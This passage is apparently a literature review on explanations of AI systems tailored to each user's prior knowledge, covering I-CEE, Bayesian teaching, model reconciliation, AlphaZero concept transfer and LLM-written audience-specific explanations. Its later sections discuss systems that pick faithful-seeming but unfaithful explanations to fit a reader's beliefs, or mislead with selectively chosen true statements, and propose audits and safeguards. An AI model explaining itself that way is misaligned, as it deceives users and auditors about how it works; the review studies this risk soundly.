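Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, infer what a person knows from how she labels pictures. Their method explains an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes, by showing the user some of its training images. Each image comes with the classifier's label and a heat map of the areas that mattered most. Different users see different images, which the program chooses in four steps:

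1. It finds concepts inside the classifier. The network turns each region of a picture into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The program looks for m directions in that space such that the classifier's predictions can be recovered from how strongly each region lines up with each direction. A direction might correspond to redness or to a round outline, but nobody has to name it.
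2. The user labels some pictures herself.
3. The program gives her an expertise value between 0 and 1 for each concept. It multiplies the concept's scores by that value, runs the result through the rest of the classifier, and adjusts the values until the output matches her labels as closely as possible.
4. It uses this imitation of her to choose the training images from which she should learn most.

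In symbols, the imitation is

g(x) = h(Ξ(ω · s(x))).

Here s(x) is the concept scores of picture x, and ω is the user's expertise values. The function Ξ turns the scores back into the network's internal numbers, and h is the rest of the network. Only ω differs between users. If every value in ω is 1, the user sorts pictures much as the classifier does.

For step 4, Rong and colleagues draw on the hypercorrection effect, a finding from psychology that people learn more from correcting a mistake if they had been confident in it. They want to show the user pictures on which she is confident of a different label from the classifier's. The score they give each picture is

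g(y | x) − g(y | x, e),

where y is the classifier's label and e is the heat map, which the program lays over the picture so that only the highlighted areas show clearly. The score is therefore the drop in her estimated probability for the classifier's label when she can see only what the classifier relied on.

This formula gives low scores to confident errors, which the psychology suggests favoring. If she gives the classifier's label a probability of 5%, she is confidently wrong about the classifier, but her probability can't drop by more than 5 percentage points. A picture on which it falls from 90% to 30% scores far higher. On that picture she agreed with the classifier at first, but for a different reason; she may have recognized a bird by its belly while the classifier used the head. Such pictures could well help teach her what the classifier uses, but the method's success wouldn't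 be evidence for the hypercorrection effect.

### Mistakes as well as gaps

The imitation labels every picture, and its labels can be wrong. This is an advantage over a user summary, because Jung and Nardelli's measure uses the summary only to group cases that share a value.

For example, a bank uses the same model, 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃, to score loan applicants on income, time in the job and savings, and lends to anyone who scores above 0. An officer never considers time in the job, so her expertise values are 1, 0 and 1, and her forecast is 2x₁ + x₃. For an applicant at (1, −2.5, 1), she expects a score of 3 and an approval, but the model gives −0.75 and the bank refuses the loan. A user summary with the same content would show that her average uncertainty is 2.25 in variance, all of it from time in the job, but it wouldn't identify this applicant as someone she will get wrong.

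Expertise values can't represent every mistake, though, because they can only reduce the influence of concepts that the classifier uses. No setting of the three values describes an officer who judges people by their handwriting, which the model doesn't use. The values also can't describe the officer whose guesses are always reversed. Her forecasts run against the model's on every feature, and since the values must lie between 0 and 1, the closest match is 0 for all three. She would count as knowing nothing, which is still better than counting as fully informed, as she does under conditional entropy.

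### The user as a learner

Bayesian teaching starts from what a person believes before seeing any explanation. It treats her as a learner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it looks for the examples that would bring those beliefs closest to how the model actually works:

P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(examples).

P(rule) is her belief beforehand. Suppose a bank refuses people with late payments, and each possible rule, if it were the real one, would account for 90% of decisions. One officer is 80% sure that the bank refuses people with low incomes and gives the true rule 20%. She sees the refusal of someone with a high income, late payments and an address in a poor district. Her old theory made that refusal unlikely, so her belief in the true rule rises from 20% to

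(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

Her colleague is 80% sure that the bank refuses people from poor districts and 20% sure that it refuses people who pay late. He expected this refusal under both theories, so seeing it doesn't change his confidence in either. He needs to see a late payer from a rich district whom the bank refused, because only the late-payment theory would explain that refusal.

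The mathematics thus allows different explanations for different people, and like the expertise values, it can describe someone whose beliefs are wrong. This requires listing the theories each person might hold and how strongly they hold them. The 2021 work on image classifiers that Rong and colleagues use as their baseline avoids this by using one simulated learner for everyone. Its program picks example images that would lead this learner to give a new picture the same label as the classifier.

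### How well did I-CEE work?

Rong and colleagues began with drawings of red and orange cubes and cylinders, which form four classes. One simulated user told the drawings apart only by colour and another only by shape. The program estimated each user's expertise in eight concepts, and the four highest values for one user were the four lowest for the other. The colour user learned to predict the classifier's output well from images chosen for that user, but badly from those chosen for the shape user. With Bayesian teaching, it made little difference which user the images were chosen for.

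They then used three sets of photographs: small pictures of everyday things, birds, and German road signs. In each set, the simulated user could sort four similar classes into only two groups. The bird user, for instance, called both crested and least auklets "crested", and both parakeet and rhinoceros auklets "parakeet". The program retrained the simulated user on the selected images, then measured how often it predicted the classifier's label for new ones.

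- On road signs, I-CEE did clearly better than Bayesian teaching.
- On birds, it did best of all the methods once the user had seen at least 24 images, a fifth of the training set.
- On everyday things, it beat Bayesian teaching but lost to two methods from active learning, a field that studies which examples a machine should learn from next. Rong and colleagues suspect that the heat maps were too vague on such small pictures.

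With 64 concepts, the imitation of the simulated user reproduced all of the user's own labels for signs but only 63% of those for birds. The user chose between only two labels, so always guessing the same one would have been right about half the time.

In the study with people, Rong and colleagues compared I-CEE and Bayesian teaching on birds and road signs. They recruited 100 participants online and assigned 50 to each method. The participants first studied the two groups of images as the simulated user saw them and wrote down how to tell the groups apart. They then looked at 20 images with heat maps and predicted the classifier's label for 15 new images from all four classes.

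| Measure | Road signs | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's label | 11.5% better with I-CEE (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| Predicting its label when it was wrong | Not reported | 46.3% with I-CEE, 40.3% with Bayesian teaching |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding | Higher with I-CEE (p = 0.037) | 5.14 and 5.02 out of 7, not significant |

The result on the classifier's mistakes is weak, because the classifier got only 6 of the 15 bird images wrong. The gap is about a third of an image per person, and Rong and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also report that people who saw I-CEE's images agreed more about which part of a bird the classifier used. About 68% named the head for the rhinoceros auklet, but their agreement doesn't show that the classifier used the head.

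The gain on road signs is statistically solid, but it isn't evidence that the system had found out what participants knew, because nobody estimated their expertise. The opening task was meant to make them think like the simulated user, and everyone in a group saw images chosen for that one user. Bayesian teaching may also have been at a disadvantage. Rong and colleagues changed how it selects images, leaving out those it would normally take from a contrasting class, and they say its road-sign examples covered the important features of only two of the four classes. Participants who saw nothing useful about the other two classes would do worse whatever they already knew.

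Another open question, as Rong and colleagues acknowledge, is how many labels a real user would have to give. The training set for the four birds has about 120 images, and the program has to estimate 64 expertise values. Someone who labelled all 120 images would give fewer than two labels per value, and would already have seen every image the program could choose from.

### Explaining only the disagreement

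Researchers in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions, use an approach called model reconciliation. The program keeps two models, its own and an estimate of the user's. Each contains facts about the situation and rules about what actions do and cost. A plan puzzles the user if it is the best in the program's model but not in hers. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to her model that makes the plan the best there too.

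Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor of 20, 35 or 50 metres, and it takes the longest. The shortest is locked, boxes block the middle one, and the café is closed. The robot has this information, but the user doesn't. Telling her about the locked door isn't enough, because she would then expect the robot to take the middle corridor. She also needs to hear about the boxes, but not about the café, which doesn't affect the route. A colleague who has already tried the locked door needs to hear only about the boxes.

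This approach can describe the refused applicant who knows her own finances but not how the bank scores them, because her model contains rules as well as facts. It can also describe false beliefs, which the explanation then corrects. However, someone has to write her model down.

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose building up part of it from past conversations. They have household robots in mind, which deal with the same few people for years. The robot reasons with explicit facts and rules, and it keeps a record of how much reason it has to think that the user shares each one:

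| Support | For a fact | For a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The user told the robot | The user explicitly endorsed it |
| Medium | The robot knows the user has seen it | The user has followed it |
| Weak | The user has agreed with it before | The robot has used it and the user didn't object |

When the user asks why the robot did something, the robot searches the facts and rules behind that action and reports the one with the least support.

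In their example, a robot has put a birthday cake on the patio. It reasoned that the cake must stay cool, that it is too big for the fridge, and that the patio is cool today. The user knows all of this except the temperature outside, and had expected to find the cake in the hallway. If the robot explained its last step, it would say that it used an alternative place because the fridge was unsuitable. If it explained its most specific rule, it would say that the cake didn't fit in the fridge. Neither would tell her anything new. Nothing in earlier exchanges suggests that she knows the temperature, so the robot mentions that. If she had been outside but didn't know the size of the fridge, the robot should instead say that the cake was too big for it.

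This method takes no extra effort from the user, and its record changes as she learns, unlike a fixed user summary. But a lack of support shows only that a fact hasn't come up, so she may still know it. A new robot has no record, so every fact would tie for last place. Silence is also poor evidence of agreement, since people often put up with things they dislike. Spillner and colleagues recognize that several facts may lack support at once and that old support can mislead when someone changes her mind. They haven't tested their proposal with users, and they limit it to settings like the home because giving everyone a consistent or complete explanation may matter more in medicine or law.

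### What human games don't contain

A system can also estimate what people know from what they have produced, without asking them. Chess is well suited to this because many games between strong players have been recorded. It also has AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

AlphaZero and human players share a good deal of knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read off the network's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the part that is not shared. Like Rong and colleagues, they treat a concept as a direction among the network's internal numbers. They put the candidates through two filters:

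- Novelty: they keep a concept if patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe it better than patterns from human games do.
- Teachability: they keep it if another program that lacks the concept can learn it from a few example positions and apply it to new ones.

They then gave positions illustrating the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, the highest rank of chess player. The grandmasters tried some positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried others, and all four improved. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

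The novelty filter follows the same principle as conditional mutual information, since it removes what the recipient already knows before the selection of what to show. But it applies to a whole population, so all four grandmasters counted as knowing everything in the human games and nothing more. This assumption is reasonable for people who have studied such games all their lives, but not for a beginner, to whom most of what the filter removes would be new. Games are also an incomplete record of what players know, because a player may understand an idea and decide not to use it. With four participants, the study shows that such teaching can work at the highest level, but not how often it would work or how much the novelty filter contributed.

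A concept may be new to a person because it is beyond her. The teachability filter deals with this problem, which a model of the user's knowledge leaves out. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones. If other networks are similar, many of the concepts that a program finds in their deeper layers will match nothing people have a word for. I-CEE has no filter for this, and its users have to work out from heat maps what a concept is.

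### Borrowing from other users

A system that already has information about many users needs less from a new one. The crudest approach sorts users into groups such as experts and beginners, but Schneider and Handali note that people in the same group can still differ in ways that matter. Karner describes a finer approach for robots, by Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), which learns the types of user and identifies each user's type during the interaction.

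A system can ask far fewer questions if it sorts people into types and gives everyone of the same type the same explanations. If there are 16 equally common types and people answer reliably, four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a person's type, provided each question divides the remaining types in half (log₂ 16 = 4). Unreliable answers would make more questions necessary.

Karner's proposed network for imitating many users would replace the types with a continuous description. The network would receive the case and a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the user. The network that chooses the explanations would receive the same embedding. Training on the first users would be demanding, since it would have to set both the shared networks and each person's embedding. For a new user, the program would adjust only her embedding until the imitation fits the few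 examples she has given. I-CEE's imitation already has this form, with the classifier's concepts as the shared part and the 64 expertise values as the embedding.

Karner hasn't tested the idea. The number of examples needed depends on how people's knowledge varies. If loan officers differ mainly in how much weight they give to debt and to income, two numbers describe an officer, and a handful of judgements would be enough to estimate them. If each officer has picked up a different set of habits, the embedding must be longer, and a new officer would have to supply almost as many judgements as if she were the first. The shared network can also represent only the kinds of difference present in its training data. If it was trained on loan officers, it may have no embedding that describes a refused applicant, and the program would treat her as the officer she most resembles.

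## Do tailored explanations help people, and can they mislead?

A direct test of tailoring would show some people an explanation chosen for what they already know, show similar people a standard one of the same length, and then ask everyone to predict the model's next output. Few experiments come close to this design. In I-CEE's study with people, for example, everyone in a group saw images chosen for the same simulated user. Most other studies tailor explanations to personality or education instead of knowledge of the case, and many measure only whether people like the explanations.

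### Hints from a tutoring program

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, studied a program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving puzzles with many constraints. The program gives a hint when a student behaves like earlier students who learned little. The researchers added six pages that explain why and how the program chose the hint. They recruited 72 students, of whom 47 received a hint, 30 with access to the explanations and 17 without.

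The study, published in 2021, measured learning as the improvement between two tests, divided by the largest improvement possible. The average was 0.49 for students who opened the explanations and 0.45 for students without them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.7). Students who read explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful. But the comparison left out six students who never opened the explanations, so the two groups may also have differed in motivation.

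The researchers also measured 11 traits and abilities, and the argument for tailoring came from how these related to the effects of explanations. Explanations seemed to help less conscientious students learn and to hinder conscientious ones (p = 0.035). They also made the hints less confusing for strong readers and more confusing for weak ones (p = 0.0016). Both results need to be replicated. With 11 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 43% chance of at least one significant result even if no trait matters, and the reading result was one of 99 combinations of a trait and a rating.

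This study didn't test whether personalized explanations improve trust and engagement, though *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman, 2025) cites it as evidence that they do. The pages described each student's own actions, because the program had judged those actions, but the design was the same whatever the student's traits.

A later study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), compared two versions of a program among students who scored low on both conscientiousness and "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys hard thinking). Sixteen students used the original version and had to click to see an explanation. For another 20, the first page of the explanation opened with the hint, and if they closed it within 27 seconds, they saw a message asking them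 to reconsider. This second group spent an average of 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 7 seconds for the first group, and had a learning gain of 0.7, compared with 0.2.

That is a difference of almost three standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for a window that opens by itself. The 0.2 is also well below the 0.45 that students achieved without explanations in the earlier study, though those students had more varied traits. Both versions gave the same explanations and differed only in how they delivered them. Everyone in the study was the type of student the new version was meant for. If it would help all students equally, the program could use it for everyone. Testing whether the program needs to adapt would require giving both versions to conscientious students too.

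Some earlier experiments tailored the content of explanations to the person. Bahel and colleagues describe a tutoring program that gave each student a one-sentence reason for its suggestion, suited to whether the student cared more about learning or finishing quickly, and this improved learning. Conati and colleagues cite a study of recommendations in which explanations mentioned only the attributes that interested the person. People were more satisfied with these explanations, but not with the recommended items.

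### Personality is not knowledge

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked whether personal traits predict how well people understand explanations. They gave 149 people 20 minutes to check online comments that a program had classified as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words in each comment that mattered most to its classification. Participants then answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

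Age and five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in these scores. Older people scored lower, by about 1.6 points for every 30 years, as did people more open to new experiences. Gender and previous experience with AI made no detectable difference. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that non-expert users may be more alike than different, and question whether personalizing explanations to fine-grained traits is worthwhile.

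This is a reasonable warning about personality, but it gives little evidence about prior knowledge. The researchers chose comments because judging them takes no special expertise, so the participants probably knew similar amounts about the task. Their experience with AI also varied little, with everyone between 1 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Since they all saw the same kind of explanation, we can learn from the study who understood it best, but not who would have done better with another kind.

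The study also found a correlation of only 0.01 between how well people thought they understood the system and their actual scores, which is a reason to distrust ratings.

### When knowledge varies

The same person can know more about one case than another. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. For each problem, they said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. When they knew the answer, they judged most accurately if they saw the AI's solution without an explanation. When they couldn't solve the problem, they did much better with an explanation, such as a summary of the AI's reasoning.

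This fits Chen and colleagues' point that someone who knows the right answer can spot a mistake from the prediction alone. It is some of the better evidence for tailoring, because it concerns decisions and individual cases. If a system could identify which problems a person can solve, it should explain only the others. However, participants rated their own familiarity, and the experiment didn't include a system that adapted to it.

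Explanations that repeat what people already know might also do harm. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations made people trust a trustworthy system less than no explanation did. The paper mentions an earlier experiment in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told them things they already knew. Nobody has tested that cause separately, and the explanations may have been too long.

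*Transferable XAI* (2026) tested whether explanations can build on existing knowledge. It explained a second prediction task by relating it to a first, for example by describing how a factor's influence changes between them. In a study with 400 people, those given these explanations remembered the factors better than those given a separate explanation of the second task. They also better understood how the tasks were related. However, the explanations were based on the first task, not on an estimate of what each participant knew.

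### Explanations written for a stated audience

Language models have made one kind of tailoring very easy. A developer can add an instruction such as "explain this to a patient without technical training" and get a different text. Finding out whether that text suits the patient takes more work.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explains medical predictions to three audiences: machine-learning engineers, medical experts and people with no technical background. For each patient, the system chooses between SHAP, LIME and Anchor (which produces if-then rules), and a language model rewrites the result for the chosen audience. A language model playing the part of the readers then rated the explanations, and the average ratings for the three methods ranged from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5 on two sets of patient data. The researchers leave testing with people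 to future work. They also had no untailored version for comparison, so even similar ratings from people wouldn't show that tailoring helped.

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested tailored explanations with people, using general questions such as why the sky is blue. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 400 questions for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education, and raters guessed which readers each answer was for. The majority guess was right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Most of the answers seemed to be at high-school level. The researchers also collected answers from websites for 40 of the questions, and raters identified the level of those answers 79% of the time.

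In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues asked learners whether an explanation introduced a concept they didn't know and, if so, whether it connected to something they did know. An explanation counted as informative only if both answers were yes. The next explanation was more advanced if the concept wasn't new, and simpler if it was new but unconnected. This method is closer to user-dependent explanation than guessing a reading level is, although the learners judged their own knowledge and took no test afterwards.

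For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level explanation was informative for only 19% of the questions. The researchers used only explanations that earlier raters had placed at the intended level, so choosing the right level doesn't ensure that the content is new. Averaged over all groups, website explanations were informative more often than GPT-4's, by about 20% in relative terms.

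Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote five versions of its answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of uncommon words rose at every step for 46% of the questions. Five versions in random order would show this pattern less than 1% of the time. But between the two most advanced levels, the share rose for only 55% of the questions, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so current models may do better.

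*Mind the Prompt* (2026) studied explanations for construction plans and found that people identified an explanation's intended audience 49.8% of the time. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) tested an assistant that adapted its answers to the expertise of people taking a test, who rated it slightly more helpful than an ordinary assistant (3.08 against 2.84) but slightly harder to understand. Experts thought the adapted answers suited their level better, while non-experts thought the ordinary ones did. The researchers suspect that the answers adapted for non-experts still contained advanced terms.

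People tend to like explanations from language models. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of programs that detect fake reviews, participants preferred written explanations to highlighted words on all six qualities they rated. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a written explanation to technical charts raised people's trust and their sense of understanding. Neither study adapted its explanations to individual readers, and Nimmo and colleagues found that a sense of understanding can be a poor guide to actual understanding.

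### What a profile leaves out

A user summary u describes what a person makes of one particular case. A profile such as "non-technical user" describes the person, so it stays the same whichever patient or loan applicant the prediction is about. If the system knows only the profile, u is constant, and the most informative explanation is the same for a cardiologist as for a patient, as long as both may receive the same kinds of explanation. A profile is useful for deciding which kinds to allow, such as how long an explanation should be and whether it may contain formulas.

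The three loan officers from the earlier example could all have the profile "experienced loan officer". A system using only this profile might show all three the applicant's income, although the second officer already knows it and the third would learn far more from the applicant's savings.

A language model can go further by guessing what such a reader would know. If the prompt identifies the reader as a cardiologist, the model may omit that high blood pressure strains the heart. In effect, it makes up a user summary as it writes. The guess may be good, but nobody can check it unless someone records it. One way to check it would be to have the model predict what the cardiologist expects for each patient, and then ask the cardiologist.

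Remembering past conversations doesn't solve this either. In *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) point out that a chatbot's memory may not separate what users know from what they misunderstand. For example, someone who has asked about debt five times may know a lot about it or still be confused. They propose a system that keeps updating its model of the audience during the conversation, but they describe it as a vision and have not tested it.

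### Fitting what people believe

A system can use someone's beliefs to leave out what they already know, as Jung and Nardelli's rule tends to do, or to give reasons that agree with what they already think. Agreement makes an explanation easier to accept. Schneider and Handali count it among the most important criteria for whether people find an explanation understandable, but warn that an explanation may become less faithful as it gets closer to the user's beliefs.

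Suppose a program detects pneumonia mainly from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and only partly from the lungs. An explanation that highlights the label has a faithfulness of 0.95, but a doctor's beliefs give it a fit of only 0.2. One that highlights the lungs has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a fit of 0.9. If the system picks the explanation with the highest value of

faithfulness + λ × fit,

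it will highlight the lungs whenever λ is above 0.5. The doctor will find this convincing and won't learn about the label, which is the thing she most needs to know.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested how people respond to such explanations while controlling some of what the participants knew. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. One task was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only the students to do. Another was to tell monarchs from a similar species, which they taught everyone to do. The third was to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, which the doctors could already do.

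Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a faithfulness score close to 0 or 1, which the researchers had explained to participants. The researchers made up the explanations so that the highlighted part either matched or contradicted what an expert would look for.

| Faithfulness score | Highlighted part | What it reveals about the model | Experts' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Matches expert knowledge | It uses sensible evidence | Higher |
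| High | Contradicts it | It uses the wrong evidence | Lower |
| Low | Matches expert knowledge | Very little | Higher |
| Low | Contradicts it | Very little | Lower |

People who knew the task trusted a model more when the highlighted part matched their knowledge. People who didn't know it tended to rely on the faithfulness score, although some of those results weren't statistically significant. The students were the experts on the sexes of butterflies and the doctors were the experts on X-rays, but the pattern was the same for both tasks. This suggests that knowledge of the task, rather than profession, made the difference.

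The experts were right to distrust a model that used the wrong evidence, but they also mistakenly trusted a model because of a sensible explanation that didn't reflect how it worked. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people accept predictions more readily when the highlighted feature fits their intuition. A system that learned what each expert looks for could exploit this tendency. But the study was small and asked about imaginary models, and the explanations weren't tailored to individuals.

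Evidence also suggests that people sometimes respond differently when explanations are unfaithful. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people using a 97%-accurate classifier reported the same trust whether its explanations were faithful or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted a language model's answers less when the researchers had told it to give dishonest reasons. An explanation chosen to agree with the reader's beliefs would presumably be harder to recognize as unfaithful than a random one.

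Persuasion is also a worry. Schneider and Handali list it among the purposes of personalizing an explanation, and note that it is common in systems that recommend products. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or consistent. A company that chose explanations by how often customers accepted them would therefore favour convincing ones, whether or not they were faithful. None of these experiments had a system choose reasons to suit each person's beliefs and then measured how often people made mistakes by following it, so the size of this danger is unknown.

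### Auditing a system that tells everyone something different

Tailoring explanations to the reader gives an auditor more to check. A bank with 1,000 applications and 20 types of reader has 20,000 explanations to compare with the model, instead of 1,000 if everyone gets the same explanation of each prediction. Faults that affect only one type of reader are also harder to find. If 5% of all explanations are misleading, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the fault affects 5% of the explanations for just one of the 20 types, and all types are equally common, the auditor needs a sample of about 1,200 for the same chance.

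Checking explanations one at a time may not be enough, because a system can mislead applicants with true statements by selecting the ones each is least likely to dispute. To detect this, an auditor would have to keep the application the same, change the information about the reader, and compare the explanations.

Even then, a difference wouldn't prove a fault, because the system is meant to give people different explanations. The auditor would need a record of what the system assumed about each reader and why it gave that explanation. If the system used months of conversation, the bank would also have to keep those conversations, with some loss of privacy.

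Schneider and Handali suggest that everyone should receive explanations of equal quality, including equal faithfulness, which is a standard an auditor could apply. A bank could unintentionally fail to meet it, for example if simplifying explanations for non-experts made them less accurate. Meske and colleagues ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation leads to a bad decision. The question matters for their own proposal, which favours "contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate".

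### Safeguards

Schneider and Handali recommend measuring the faithfulness of the tailored and standard explanations in the same way, then weighing any loss of faithfulness against the gain in understanding. A stricter rule would discard unfaithful explanations before considering the user. In the X-ray example, a minimum faithfulness of 0.9 would rule out highlighting the lungs, however much the doctor liked it.

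A measurement of faithfulness has to cover the text the user reads. Corrales and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the LIME and SHAP outputs, but not of the text that the language model made from them. If the language model added a false reason while simplifying, their scores would stay the same.

Han and colleagues want researchers to develop simple measures of faithfulness and teach people how to interpret explanations. Their experiment is discouraging, because the experts were shown a faithfulness score and still relied on what they already knew. More thorough training might work better, but they didn't test it.

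Readers could also do the tailoring themselves. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly from research and technical fields, a slider with five levels of complexity. Thirteen of them valued the flexibility, although ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. Readers can move the slider to see the other versions, so the tailoring isn't hidden from them. But the study asked what people thought of the slider and didn't test whether it protected them from being misled. A complexity slider also wouldn't reveal that someone else had received a different reason, since complexity is only one of the things a system can vary.

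*Adjust for Trust* proposes adapting explanations to the user's trust instead of their beliefs, by giving supporting explanations only when trust is low. This is meant to make people reject good advice less often without accepting bad advice correspondingly more often. The method requires a good estimate of trust, and low trust may be justified if the model is often wrong.

Schneider and Handali distinguish between whether people accept an explanation and what it enables them to do, such as predict the model's decisions. In the X-ray example, a doctor who had seen only the lungs highlighted would probably mispredict the model's decision if someone removed the hospital's label from the image.
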